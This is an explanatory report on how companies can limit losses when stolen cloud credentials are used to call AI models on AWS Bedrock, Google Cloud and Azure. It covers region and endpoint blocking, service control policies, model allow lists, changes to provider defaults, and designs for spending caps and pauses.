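Such a sum isn't possible for Gemini, because the usage tiers apply only to the global endpoint, according to Google Cloud's *Consumption options*. Google Cloud publishes no threshold for the other endpoints but runs them on separate pools of capacity, so a thief whose requests fail on one endpoint might succeed on another.

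The global endpoint also provides a faster service at a higher price. In *Priority PayGo*, Google Cloud gives every organisation 10 million TPM for each Gemini Pro model without requiring it to build up usage first. That is 20 times the Tier 1 threshold for ordinary requests. Priority requests can exceed this limit when there is capacity, so it is a guide to an owner's exposure and not a maximum.

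#### Why a location policy does not stop model calls

Google Cloud has an organisation-level policy that limits where customers can create resources, but it doesn't restrict calls to Gemini or Claude on any of the three kinds of endpoint. Google Cloud's *Services that support restricting resource locations* explains that the models in its catalogue are not the customer's resources. Google Cloud enforces the policy in Agent Studio, the website for trying out models, but not when programs call the platform. An administrator who tested the policy in Agent Studio could wrongly conclude that it also blocks programs that use a stolen credential.

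#### Blocking endpoints

Google Cloud's *Restrict endpoint usage* describes a different policy that does act on calls. The administrator lists network addresses, and Google Cloud refuses requests sent to them but leaves all others open. For Vertex AI, Google Cloud names the global address and nearly 40 regional ones. A company that uses only one region would have to block the global address and every other regional one, then add the address of any new region Google Cloud opens.

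Google Cloud's list for Vertex AI doesn't include the US and EU multi-region addresses, so an administrator should test whether the policy can block them. Some services also have alternative forms of their global address. Google Cloud maintains groups that cover these variants for many products but lists none for Vertex AI, so the administrator has to enter each variant.

Blocking the global address is likely to break more than blocking an unused region. Google Cloud recommends the global endpoint, so many programs probably use it. Those programs would lose Priority PayGo and have to move to an endpoint with less spare capacity. Other features, such as Vector Search, share the same address and could also stop working. Before enforcing the policy, administrators can run it in a test mode that records which requests it would have refused.

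A rule set on a single project can override the company's rule, but setting one requires the Organization Policy Administrator role, so a thief whose key can only call models could not override the company's rule this way.

### Limiting exposure and data residency

Companies often restrict regions for data residency, the requirement to keep data within a particular country or area. The same controls can limit exposure, but a rule that meets one aim may do little for the other, because residency depends on where the model processes the data and exposure depends on how many quotas a caller can use.

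A German company that must keep data in the EU might block Bedrock's global profiles and leave six EU regions open. This could meet the residency requirement, but a thief would still have up to six regional quotas for each model. An American company with no residency requirement might allow calls only from Northern Virginia and permit global inference. Its requests could run anywhere in the world, but a thief could use only one source region's quotas.

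The same difference appears on Azure. A company can keep processing in Europe by forbidding Global Standard deployments, but other deployment types still have a separate quota in each region. To reduce the number of quotas, the company also needs a rule limiting where people can create resources.

Google Cloud's regional endpoints may process requests outside the region they are named for. For example, a request to us-central1, the Iowa region, may run anywhere in the United States, according to Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed*. This matters to a company that has promised to keep data in one state, but it doesn't affect exposure. Google Cloud also warns that blocking endpoints is not a data residency commitment, so a company with legal duties should rely on its contract terms for those.

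## Restricting models across an organisation

Blocking regions reduces the number of quotas a thief can use for each model. A company can also restrict models by replacing the platform's open default with a rule that permits only a few models or none. A thief who steals an administrator's credential can remove the account's own rules, so the restriction still holds only if the company set it at a level above the account.

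### Rules inside an AWS account and above it

Inside an AWS account, permission policies determine what each user and program may do. If a chatbot's key can call any model on Bedrock, the simplest fix is a permission policy that limits the key to a single model. Such a policy doesn't restrict administrators for long, because they can edit it.

A company writes a service control policy (SCP) in its management account and attaches it to one account, to a group of accounts called an organisational unit, or to the whole organisation. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, an SCP grants no permissions and only limits those that identities in an account can have. A call to a model succeeds only if the account's own policies allow it and no SCP that applies to the account blocks it. SCPs limit even administrators and the root user, the identity created with the account, so the attacker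 in the Wiz case could not call a model even with an administrator's key.

Bedrock's guardrails, which filter harmful content, can also be set for one account or for the whole organisation. Sonrai Security's *Enforcing AI Governance Across AWS Organizations*, a guide from a company that sells tools for limiting cloud permissions, notes that anyone with the right permission can undo guardrails set inside an account, but that undoing those set for the organisation requires access to the management account.

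Service control policies (SCPs) do not restrict the management account. Someone who steals an administrator's key to that account can call models and remove the policies from every other account, so a company should keep ordinary programs and long-lived keys out of the management account. AWS also exempts service-linked roles, which its own services use to act for a customer, and a few tasks unrelated to Bedrock. If someone switches off SCPs for the organisation, AWS detaches all of them, and switching the feature back on does not reattach them.

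A company can add its own exemptions, such as one for a role that staff use in emergencies. If that role is in the same account as the stolen key, a thief with administrator permissions may be able to use it. An administrator may also be able to remove an account from its organisation, which would free it from every SCP, so the company should deny that action as well.

A small company can easily apply an SCP where it has no effect, because SCPs do not restrict an organisation's management account, which is the account that created the organisation. If the retailer created an organisation from its only account, an SCP would not restrict the website's keys. The retailer would need a second account as the management account, with the website's account below it. It would also have to turn on all of the organisation's features, because SCPs are not available in an organisation that only combines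 bills.

### Deny lists and allow lists on Bedrock

A deny list names the models to block and permits the rest. AWS's *Unlock new possibilities* gives an example that blocks models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Meta. Models from any other company remain available, including those AWS adds later, until someone extends the list.

Bedrock's catalogue changes enough that a deny list can miss providers. AWS has published two versions of its list of companies whose models customers can use without a Marketplace subscription. AWS's *Use product ID condition keys to control access* lists eleven companies, and the other version lists six. A deny list based on the shorter version would have missed Google, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, NVIDIA, xAI and Z.AI.

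An allow list permits named models and refuses all others. In 2025, AWS extended the SCP language so that a single statement can deny every model except those listed. A new model then stays blocked until someone adds it to the list. AWS recommends this approach, saying it is impractical to list every blocked model. An entry can cover one version of one model or a whole family, such as Amazon's Nova models. A family entry saves work, but it also allows later models in the family, which may cost more.

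Sonrai Security prefers a thorough deny list because an allow list is harder to write than it looks. A Bedrock request can refer to things other than models, such as inference profiles, and a rule that denies everything outside the list may block those too. Calls to an approved model through a profile could then fail. Listing all the exceptions takes up space, and AWS limits the size of each policy.

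These are good reasons to test an allow list before applying it widely. But mistakes in an allow list are usually noticed quickly, because developers complain when an approved model fails, whereas a company may not learn that its deny list is out of date until it receives the bill.

Sonrai Security also describes an allow list that doesn't use a deny rule. It replaces AWS's standard policy, which allows everything, with one that allows everything except unapproved models. AWS advises against relying on such a policy because a broader permission elsewhere can override it.

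#### Which calls the rule must cover

AWS's example allow lists differ in what they deny. *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* denies every Bedrock action on anything outside the list, which suits an account with little or no use for the service. *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* denies only the two main calls for running a model. This also blocks several related calls, but AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* lists batch jobs separately, so a company using the second rule should add batch jobs to it.

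None of these examples covers the newer endpoint, bedrock-mantle, whose permissions have a different prefix. A company that copied one of the examples could block Claude on the older endpoint but leave it available on bedrock-mantle.

Sonrai Security's deny list closes this gap with a second statement that identifies models by their IDs, and AWS confirms that customers can restrict calls to bedrock-mantle by model. Sonrai's allow list covers only the older endpoint, so it needs a second statement too. A ban on Bedrock API keys has the same weakness, because AWS has a separate permission for using them on each endpoint.

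A model list can't limit every charge, because customers can reserve capacity for a model on bedrock-mantle and AWS provides no way to restrict that purchase by model. In an account that should not use AI, the company can deny every permission on both endpoints instead.

#### Why blocking subscriptions is not enough

AWS tells customers to block a model by denying permission to call it. Denying permission to subscribe through AWS Marketplace does not reliably block the model, because the first call may succeed before the automatic subscription fails.

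A subscription rule also has no effect on models sold outside Marketplace. It is unclear how many of OpenAI's models are sold this way. AWS's shorter list of such models includes OpenAI without exceptions, but the longer list includes only some of OpenAI's open-weight models, so GPT-5.6 Sol may now need a subscription. A rule that denies calls to a model works whether or not the model needs a subscription.

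### An organisation with 200 accounts

Suppose a company has 200 AWS accounts. One is the management account, five run products on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other 194 host websites, tests and old projects. The company has already submitted Anthropic's form for the whole organisation. An attacker steals an administrator's key from one of the 194, a long-established account with full default quotas.

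Without an organisation-wide rule, the thief can call any Bedrock model that AWS makes available to the account. They could spend $86,400 a day on Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone by using four regions. If nine other models had similar prices and quotas, the total would be $864,000 a day, though Bedrock's daily quota might reduce it. A permission policy inside the account would change little, because the thief could remove it.

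One allow list for the whole organisation would only reduce the total to $86,400. The list has to include Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the five AI accounts, so the thief can also call the model from an account that doesn't need it.

Two policies would protect the company better. It puts the five accounts in a separate organisational unit, as AWS recommends for AI applications, and attaches the allow list there. A second policy denies every Bedrock permission on both endpoints in the other 194 accounts. The thief then can't call any Bedrock model, but could still use an administrator's key to rent graphics processors.

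Suppose AWS adds 30 models in a year and the company wants two of them. The table shows the exposure before AWS adds the new models and the changes needed afterwards. Every list in the table covers both endpoints and names models individually.

| Policy above the accounts | What the thief can call | Daily exposure in four regions | Changes for 30 new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All ten models | $864,000 | None |
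| Deny list for every member account | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $86,400 | 28 |
| Allow list for every member account | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $86,400 | 2 |
| Allow list for the five AI accounts, everything denied in the other 194 | Nothing | $0 | 2 |

The 28 changes to the deny list are urgent, because each new model is open until someone blocks it. If an administrator reviewed the list once a month, a new model would stay open for about two weeks on average. Blocking whole families would reduce the work, but it would not cover models from a new company. The two changes to the allow list can wait until a team needs the models.

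With a single allow list, approving the two models would also raise exposure in the 194 accounts that don't use AI. The separate policies avoid this, but someone has to move a sixth team's account into the AI unit before that team can use Bedrock, and has to place every new account under one of the two policies.

The company may not know at first which five accounts use AI. AWS shows when identities in each account last tried to use a service. If a supposedly unused account shows recent attempts to use Bedrock, a team may have been experimenting, or someone may have stolen a credential. AWS advises moving accounts under a new SCP one at a time or in small groups.

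### Google Cloud's vertexai.allowedModels policy

On Google Cloud, the equivalent rule is vertexai.allowedModels, the Model Garden policy that permits everything by default. Administrators can allow all models, deny all models or write a custom list. They can apply the policy to the organisation, a folder (a group of projects) or a single project. It covers everyone there, and administrators can't exempt individual users.

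A Google Cloud project inherits the policies set above it. If the project also has its own policy, Google Cloud normally merges them, and a denial takes precedence over a permission. If a folder denies a model, the model stays blocked even if a project inside the folder allows it. But an administrator can set the project's policy to override the ones above it, which makes the model available in that project. On AWS, nothing set lower down can restore a permission that an SCP denies.

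Setting an override, like setting rules on endpoints, requires the Organization Policy Administrator role. In *Unable to Create or Retrieve Organization/Project Policies via GCP API or Postman*, Sinchana_K_R reports failing to set policies despite having an owner role. Another user replied that this requires the administrator role at the organisation level. Someone who steals an ordinary project Owner's credentials therefore can't lift the organisation's rule. A project that doesn't belong to an organisation can't have such a rule imposed from above.

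If the company had 200 Google Cloud projects instead of AWS accounts, it could deny all models for the organisation and override that policy in the five AI projects. Merging the policies would not work, because the organisation-level denial would take precedence.

The custom lists for those five projects need more upkeep than a list on AWS. Google Cloud requires administrators to name each model, so they can't approve a whole family or block all third-party models with one entry. Each entry also covers only one action, so allowing users to both call and tune a model takes two entries.

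A policy can contain at most 500 allowed and denied values. This makes a complete deny list difficult, since denying three actions for each of 167 models would take 501 values. An allow list for a few products stays far below the limit. *Vertex AI*, part of the documentation for the open-source tool Cloud Custodian, describes how to list the models from every publisher in the catalogue and pick out those still in preview. An administrator could use this list to decide which new models to approve.

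#### What the policy does not cover

The policy applies only to models in Model Garden, not to those in Model Registry, where customers track models they manage themselves. A thief with broad permissions might still run up charges for machines that host a model from Model Registry.

Google Cloud does not mention the separate Gemini API in its description of the vertexai.allowedModels policy. A company should therefore assume that the policy has no effect there, and that a project denied every Model Garden model could still run up a Gemini API bill.

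Companies that use Google Workspace, Google's office software, can turn off AI Studio for their staff. The setting applies to people who sign in with their work accounts, according to Google Workspace's *Turn Google AI Studio on or off for users*. Turning AI Studio off may prevent some new experiments, but it is unlikely to stop someone with a stolen API key.

A broader policy can block whole services. According to Google Cloud's *Restrict service usage*, this policy applies to projects that already use the service as well as new ones. The company could deny Vertex AI in every project without a particular tag, then tag the five AI projects. Anyone who can attach that tag can lift the block, so only a few people should have permission to attach it. The policy supports only certain services, so an administrator needs to check that it covers both Vertex AI and the Gemini API.

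Another policy limits which services a new API key can call if the key belongs to a service account. Google Cloud's *Organization policy constraints* lists this policy as on by default. Google's newer Gemini keys belong to service accounts, so an administrator may be able to use the policy to prevent new Gemini keys in the other 195 projects, but it would not disable existing ones.

### Azure Policy and existing deployments

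A company can control which models people deploy on Azure by using a built-in Azure Policy rule, "Cognitive Services Deployments should only use approved Registry Models". "Cognitive Services" is an old name for Azure's AI services. An administrator lists the approved publishers and the exact versions of approved models. Microsoft warns that the names are case-sensitive and that the rule takes at least 15 minutes to come into force. To block deployments that break the rule, the administrator has to choose the "Deny" effect, because "Audit" only reports them.

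Microsoft also publishes a custom policy with a list of allowed models and says it applies to Azure OpenAI. A company can set this policy on a management group, the level above subscriptions. Someone who steals a subscription Owner's credential could change policies set on that subscription, but not those set on the management group.

A policy on the subscription still helps against a stolen Contributor credential, because a Contributor can create deployments but Microsoft requires an Owner or a Resource Policy Contributor to assign policies. In the earlier example of a stolen management identity, a policy that allowed only GPT-6.2 Sol would have kept the thief from adding GPT-6.2 Astra, which accounted for four-fifths of the exposure.

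Like a rule on regions, the policy does not remove existing deployments. For the model router, Microsoft's *Govern model router deployments with Azure Policy* explains that Azure rejects a new deployment that includes an unapproved model. Azure marks an existing deployment with such a model as noncompliant, which can take up to 24 hours, and leaves the customer to change or delete it.

A thief's deployment would therefore probably keep accepting calls after the company introduced the policy. The compliance list can help responders find it, but they still have to delete it. They should also search for deployments of approved models, which a thief may have created without violating the policy.

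If a company approves exact model versions on Azure, an administrator has to add an entry for each new version, even when the model's name stays the same. Approving a publisher takes less work but may allow models the company has never considered. Before relying on approving a publisher this way, an administrator should try to deploy an unwanted model from that publisher in a test subscription.

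## Whether open defaults are worth their cost

Allow lists protect only the companies that write them. For other companies, the provider's defaults determine what a thief can use. All three providers have changed those defaults since 2024, and the table lists the main changes that took effect without any action by the customer. "Widening" means more models, higher limits or fewer checks by default, and "narrowing" means the reverse.

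| Date | Provider | Change to the default | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Google | Firebase restricts the new API keys it creates to named services | Narrowing |
| 19 August 2025 | AWS | Two OpenAI models work on Bedrock without activation | Widening |
| 15 October 2025 | AWS | All serverless models on Bedrock are on in commercial regions | Widening |
| February 2026 | AWS | The GovCloud quota for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises 25-fold | Widening |
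| March 2026 | Google | Gemini API billing accounts get monthly caps, starting in April | Narrowing |
| March 2026 | Google | Customers reach higher Gemini API tiers sooner and automatically | Widening |
| 23 March 2026 | Google | Most new Gemini API customers have to pay in advance | Narrowing |
| By May 2026 | Microsoft | Azure quotas rise automatically with use | Widening |
| 7 May 2026 | Google | The Gemini API refuses long-dormant unrestricted keys | Narrowing |
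| By June 2026 | Microsoft | Most models that Microsoft sells directly need no registration | Widening |
| June 2026 | AWS | Two new Claude models stay off until the customer changes a data setting | Narrowing |
| 19 June 2026 | Google | The Gemini API refuses all unrestricted keys | Narrowing |
| 23 June 2026 | Google | Google documents a ten-minute spending limit for some Gemini API accounts | Narrowing |
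| By July 2026 | AWS | Claude works on bedrock-mantle without Anthropic's form | Widening |
| 3 September 2026 | Microsoft | GPT-6 Astra launches on Azure for approved customers only | Narrowing |
| By 14 September 2026 | Microsoft | GPT-6 Astra is open to all Azure customers | Widening |
| 2 November 2026 | Google | Firebase is due to turn on App Check for AI Logic in all remaining projects | Narrowing |

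Google made seven of the nine changes that narrowed access, six of them after Truffle Security reported the problem with old API keys. AWS and Microsoft mostly widened access. AWS narrowed it once, to obtain consent for keeping data, and Microsoft narrowed it once but reversed the change within eleven days.

In March 2026, Google announced caps on Gemini API accounts, but PPC Land reports that in the same announcement it also lowered the payment history needed for higher tiers and made upgrades immediate. Tier 2 now requires $100 of spending and a three-day wait, down from $250 and 30 days.

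The table leaves out tools that do nothing until a customer sets them up, such as Google Cloud's spend caps and Foundry's cost controls. Torii, a software vendor, counted five new spending controls from AI and cloud companies between 18 June and 26 August 2026. Such tools help customers who already worry about their AI bills, but the retailer that has never opened Bedrock is unlikely to look for them.

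### The providers' reasons

AWS said that automatic access brought Bedrock into line with its other services, which customers control through ordinary permissions. It also said developers could start work much sooner, and models a company had already blocked by policy would stay blocked. There is a reasonable security argument for automatic access, because one set of rules is easier to check than two. Under the old system, an auditor had to check both a key's permissions and the account's list of enabled models to find out what the key could reach.

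AWS also has a commercial reason to make Bedrock easy to try, although it doesn't mention one in its explanation. New customers who have to wait for a provider's approval may go to a competitor. AWS gives new customers $100 in credits when they sign up and up to $100 more for using certain services, including Bedrock. InfoQ (2025) compares this with Azure's offer of $200 for 30 days and Google Cloud's $300 for 90 days.

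Microsoft wanted fewer refused requests and "a fairer environment for all users". The old Enterprise quotas were much larger than the Default ones, and automatic upgrades let a growing company close that gap without an enterprise agreement. The result is only partly fairer, because Microsoft still assigns higher tiers to customers with such agreements.

Google gave similar reasons for its new Gemini API tiers. Stephen and Babar wrote that the tiers would help customers "scale faster" and help ensure fair access. After The Register reported large unauthorised bills, Google kept automatic upgrades to avoid cutting off growing businesses. It also told Johnson that the whole industry faces this problem and that most cases begin with credentials leaked by customers. Google is probably right about the leaks, but this is a poor answer to customers who published their Maps keys because Google instructed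 them to.

### The case against open defaults

These reasons all concern customers who use AI and want to use more of it. Customers who never chose to use AI don't benefit from faster access, but they bear some of the risk. In several of Mandiant's cases, thieves used AI services that the victims had never activated.

Willison argues that every service billed by use should have a hard cap by default. Customers could remove it with a prominent checkbox that makes clear they will have to pay for whatever follows. He was writing mainly about AI agents that run up bills by accident, but the same cap would stop a thief. He answers the objection that businesses don't want their applications to fail by arguing that most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000.

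Heaton (2026), in *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, is more sympathetic to that objection. He describes a cap as a choice between two failures, the service stopping or the bill growing. A prototype should stop, but an online shop on its busiest day probably should not, and in his view a provider can't make that choice for the customer. He adds that most businesses have never decided which of their services should stop, so everything stays up by default, "including the things nobody is watching".

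The two positions differ less than they seem to. A provider has to choose some default for customers who never set their own, and Heaton's worry about outages applies only to customers running a service that a cap could interrupt. The retailer has no such service, so a default cap of $50 a month on model calls would not disrupt it. The provider can tell from its own records which accounts have never called a model.

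The angriest complaints are about spending limits that rise during a theft. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, Lúcio argues that Google's billing system "weaponizes its own auto-scaling billing limits" during an attack. The Fonseka case, in which a $250 limit failed to prevent a bill of about $17,000, supports his main point. A cap that rises with payments works well enough against slow overspending but fails against a thief who spends quickly in an established account.

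When providers do tighten a default, they often tighten it only for new customers. In August 2026 AWS began applying default controls that make it harder for accounts to leave an organisation, but only in new organisations created through its console. AWS's spend limits are also part of its new sign-up process. This caution is reasonable because a new restriction can break programs that already work. But older accounts are the most likely to contain forgotten keys and full default quotas.

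### Whether activating each model protected anyone

Sysdig said that Bedrock's old activation step was not a security measure, which is largely right when an intruder has an administrator's key. The intruder in the FortiGuard Labs case had such a key and used it to subscribe to a model.

But a thief whose key could call models but not enable them couldn't use any models in an unused account. A missing activation also makes a stolen key less valuable, since McCloskey found that thieves' tools record when Anthropic's form is missing. Nobody has published figures on how many stolen keys lack permission to enable models, so the total benefit of the old step is unknown.

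The activation step usually cost little. If activation takes a developer ten minutes at $120 an hour, each one costs $20, and the step pays for itself if it prevents one $20,000 theft for every 1,000 activations. In the company with 200 AWS accounts, only the five that run AI products would need activation, for a total of $100, and the other 195 would be harder to abuse at no cost.

This estimate includes only staff time. It leaves out what a company loses if a provider takes weeks to review a request, which is what many complaints about tight defaults concern.

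### What tight limits cost customers

In *Error 002*, a post on AWS's question-and-answer site, a new Free Tier customer describes losing access to every Bedrock model in every region after using the service successfully. The customer closed a first support case after one to two weeks without a reply and opened another. An AWS employee answered that support staff handle cases in the order they arrive. The customer suspected an automated restriction, but nobody on the page confirmed it. If the customer was right, AWS blocked at least one new customer from using a service that it was offering new customers credit to try.

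Established customers run into limits too. Maurice (2026), in *Rate Limit Increase*, reports an Azure quota of 50,000 tokens per minute (TPM), a sixth of the published default. His company paid for support and spent a four-digit sum on Azure each month, but its product still hit the limit. The only reply on the page is an AI-generated answer telling him to submit a quota request.

Maurice's numbers show how badly a rate quota can fit a customer's needs. At GPT-4o's prices, with tokens split evenly between input and output, 50,000 TPM would allow $13,500 of use in 30 days. That is more than the company's whole Azure bill, so its average use was probably well below the quota, and it hit the limit in busy minutes. A higher quota with a monthly spending cap would have served the company better, and could also have reduced its potential loss.

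Some customers also object to spending caps. In *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps starting Apr 2026"*, Donald asks why Google can't "just charge us and let us pay". Google had told customers in its notice to check their usage before the caps began so their services would not be interrupted. Another customer in the discussion didn't use AI Studio and could not tell whether the caps applied.

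A new cap can therefore harm people who don't read notices, just as a newly opened default can. An owner can usually end an outage by raising the cap, if the provider allows it, but a victim of theft may never get the money back. Still, a long outage could cost a company that sells the model's answers more than a moderate theft would.

Limits also fail because of errors. Abhinav describes in *Gemini API enforcing Free Tier quota after billing upgrade* how he or she paid for a higher quota in July 2025 and saw it on Google's dashboard, but the API continued to refuse requests under the free quota.

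Customers rarely write to a forum when a limit works, so these posts can't show how common the problems are. But they are a strong argument against limits that only the provider can lift. In most of them, the customer wanted more capacity and had no quick way to prove that the request was genuine. A limit that the owner can raise within minutes would avoid much of this harm.

### Whether permissions can replace activation

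AWS recommends permission policies and service control policies (SCPs) in place of activation. These policies are better than activation for a company that writes them, because an SCP stops even an administrator.

Customers who have never written a policy still get some protection, because an AWS key can do only what someone has permitted. If the retailer's website key can only read product photographs, it can't call a model. But customers who don't write their own policies tend to attach ready-made permissions, and some of those are very broad. For these customers, permissions replace activation only if whoever created the keys happened to choose narrow permissions.

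Small customers also have fewer options. The retailer would have to create a second account before an SCP could restrict its website's keys.

AWS could write the policy for such customers, and its new sign-up process already does something similar. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* lists SCPs that AWS applies to every project in the new system. One blocks nearly every service outside a few regions but exempts calls to Bedrock models. A customer who chose Ireland could therefore call a model in Tokyo, though not start a server there, and a thief with the right permissions could do the same. AWS doesn't explain the exemption. It may exist because cross-region inference fails when a policy blocks one of the destination regions.

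The same page includes a policy that denies ordinary model calls on both of Bedrock's endpoints. AWS applies it when a project nears its spend limit, so AWS can already turn off Bedrock in a single project. It could apply the same policy to projects that have never used a model and remove it when the owner asks. If that request had to come from outside the project, the policy would stop even an attacker with an administrator's key.

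### Designs between open and closed

Providers could protect unused accounts without returning to slow reviews. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Whom it protects best | Whom it delays | Whether it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator activates AI once per account | Owners of unused accounts, unless the thief has an administrator's credential | The first team to use AI in each account | Roughly, on Vertex AI; on Bedrock only for Claude, through Anthropic's form |
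| Limits stay low until the first legitimate use | Owners of unused accounts, even against an administrator's credential | New customers with heavy traffic | Partly, through AWS's reduced quotas for new accounts and the Gemini API's prepaid credit |
| Caps rise only with the owner's consent | Small customers with steady bills | Growing businesses, until the owner responds | As an option on all three platforms, though AWS has released its version to few customers |
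| Use pauses when spending jumps far above its history | Customers with small bills or none | Customers launching a product | Apparently not; Google Cloud detects such jumps but only sends alerts |

#### Activation once per account

Requiring one activation per account would keep most of the convenience that AWS wanted, because developers could then use any model their permissions allow. To be worthwhile, each activation would need to apply to only one account, unlike Anthropic's form, which enables Claude across the whole organisation when submitted once from the management account. Few users could have permission to activate. Vertex AI's version offers less protection than it appears to because the common Editor role includes that permission.

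#### Low limits until first use

AWS and Google both start some customers with low limits, but they use the wrong criteria to decide which ones. AWS looks at an account's general history, and Google counts payments for any Google Cloud service toward the Gemini API's tiers. Under both systems, the retailer looks like a trusted customer, although it has never used AI. If the limits depended on past use of models, its account would start with the same low limits as a new one.

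The provider would then need a way to recognise legitimate use, because a thief's first call looks much like a developer's. It could message the account's owner and keep the limit low until the owner confirms the use. This would also help new customers avoid the problem Ziva had on Bedrock, where AWS wanted to see use before raising the limit, but the low limit prevented that use.

Prepaid credit limits the loss without requiring the provider to tell legitimate use from abuse. Google's *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend* promises that developers can start without risking surprise charges at the end of the month, but this holds only if they leave automatic reload off.

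#### Caps that need consent

Requiring the owner's consent to raise the cap would have changed the outcome for customers like Fonseka. His charges would have stopped at $250 until he answered Google's request to raise it. A growing business would lose service only until its owner replied, and could avoid the interruption by agreeing to a higher cap in advance.

The request has to reach someone the thief can't impersonate. AWS lets only a project's owners change its spend limit, and in its new system it also blocks people and programs inside the project from using its billing permissions. That second protection ends if the customer turns on AWS's advanced features.

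AWS calls reaching a spend limit "a disruptive experience", so it sets a minimum limit that normal variations in use are unlikely to trigger. It says the limits are designed for experiments, learning and test projects. They suit production systems only if the owner can accept a short pause.

Spending can exceed even a cap the owner chose. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a customer reports setting a monthly limit of €600 and reaching €1,006.55 at the end of May 2026. Google's ten-minute delay would explain the overrun if charges accrued at about €41 a minute, which is slower than in zanbezi's case. The cap may therefore have worked as documented, but the customer says they expected a hard limit. Providers could avoid such disputes by covering the overrun.

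#### A pause after a sudden jump

A developer at the Mexican software company asked for something close to the last design. Tom's Hardware reports that he wanted Google to freeze a service until someone had reviewed an extreme jump in use.

Suppose a provider paused model calls when a day's spending passed ten times its usual level, ignoring anything below $100, and the pause took effect after ten minutes. The table shows how that rule would affect two thefts and the retailer, assuming a thief who uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 at full default quota in one Bedrock region.

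| Customer | Spending per minute | Loss with the pause | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican software company | $29 | About $390 | $82,314 |
| Tyre shop | About $200 | About $2,100 | About $14,000 |
| Retailer | $15 | About $250 | $21,600 a day |

The retailer would be protected even if nobody there changed a setting or read a notice. A developer who used a model heavily on the first day would have to confirm it once, which seems a small inconvenience.

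Google already has most of the parts. The early alerts that Nambi announced don't require customers to set a threshold, and they list the three items behind any unusual spending. Google Cloud can also pause a service through a spend cap, but it hasn't connected the alerts to the caps. AWS offers GuardDuty AI Protection, which watches for what AWS calls "cost harvesting attacks", but it is a detection service that customers pay for after a 30-day trial.

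Slow billing data is a harder problem on AWS because ordinary budgets there update at most three times a day. But AWS re:Post publishes a design for individual spending limits on Bedrock that uses records of model calls, read in near real time, and costs about $15.50 a month to run. If a customer can build that, AWS could probably build its own pause.

A pause based on past spending protects large customers much less. If a company normally spends $10,000 a day on models, a thief could add almost $90,000 a day before triggering a pause set at ten times the usual level. Lowering the trigger to twice the usual level would reduce that to $10,000, but busy days would then trigger the pause more often. Such a company would still need a cap that its owner had chosen, and someone to respond when it took effect.
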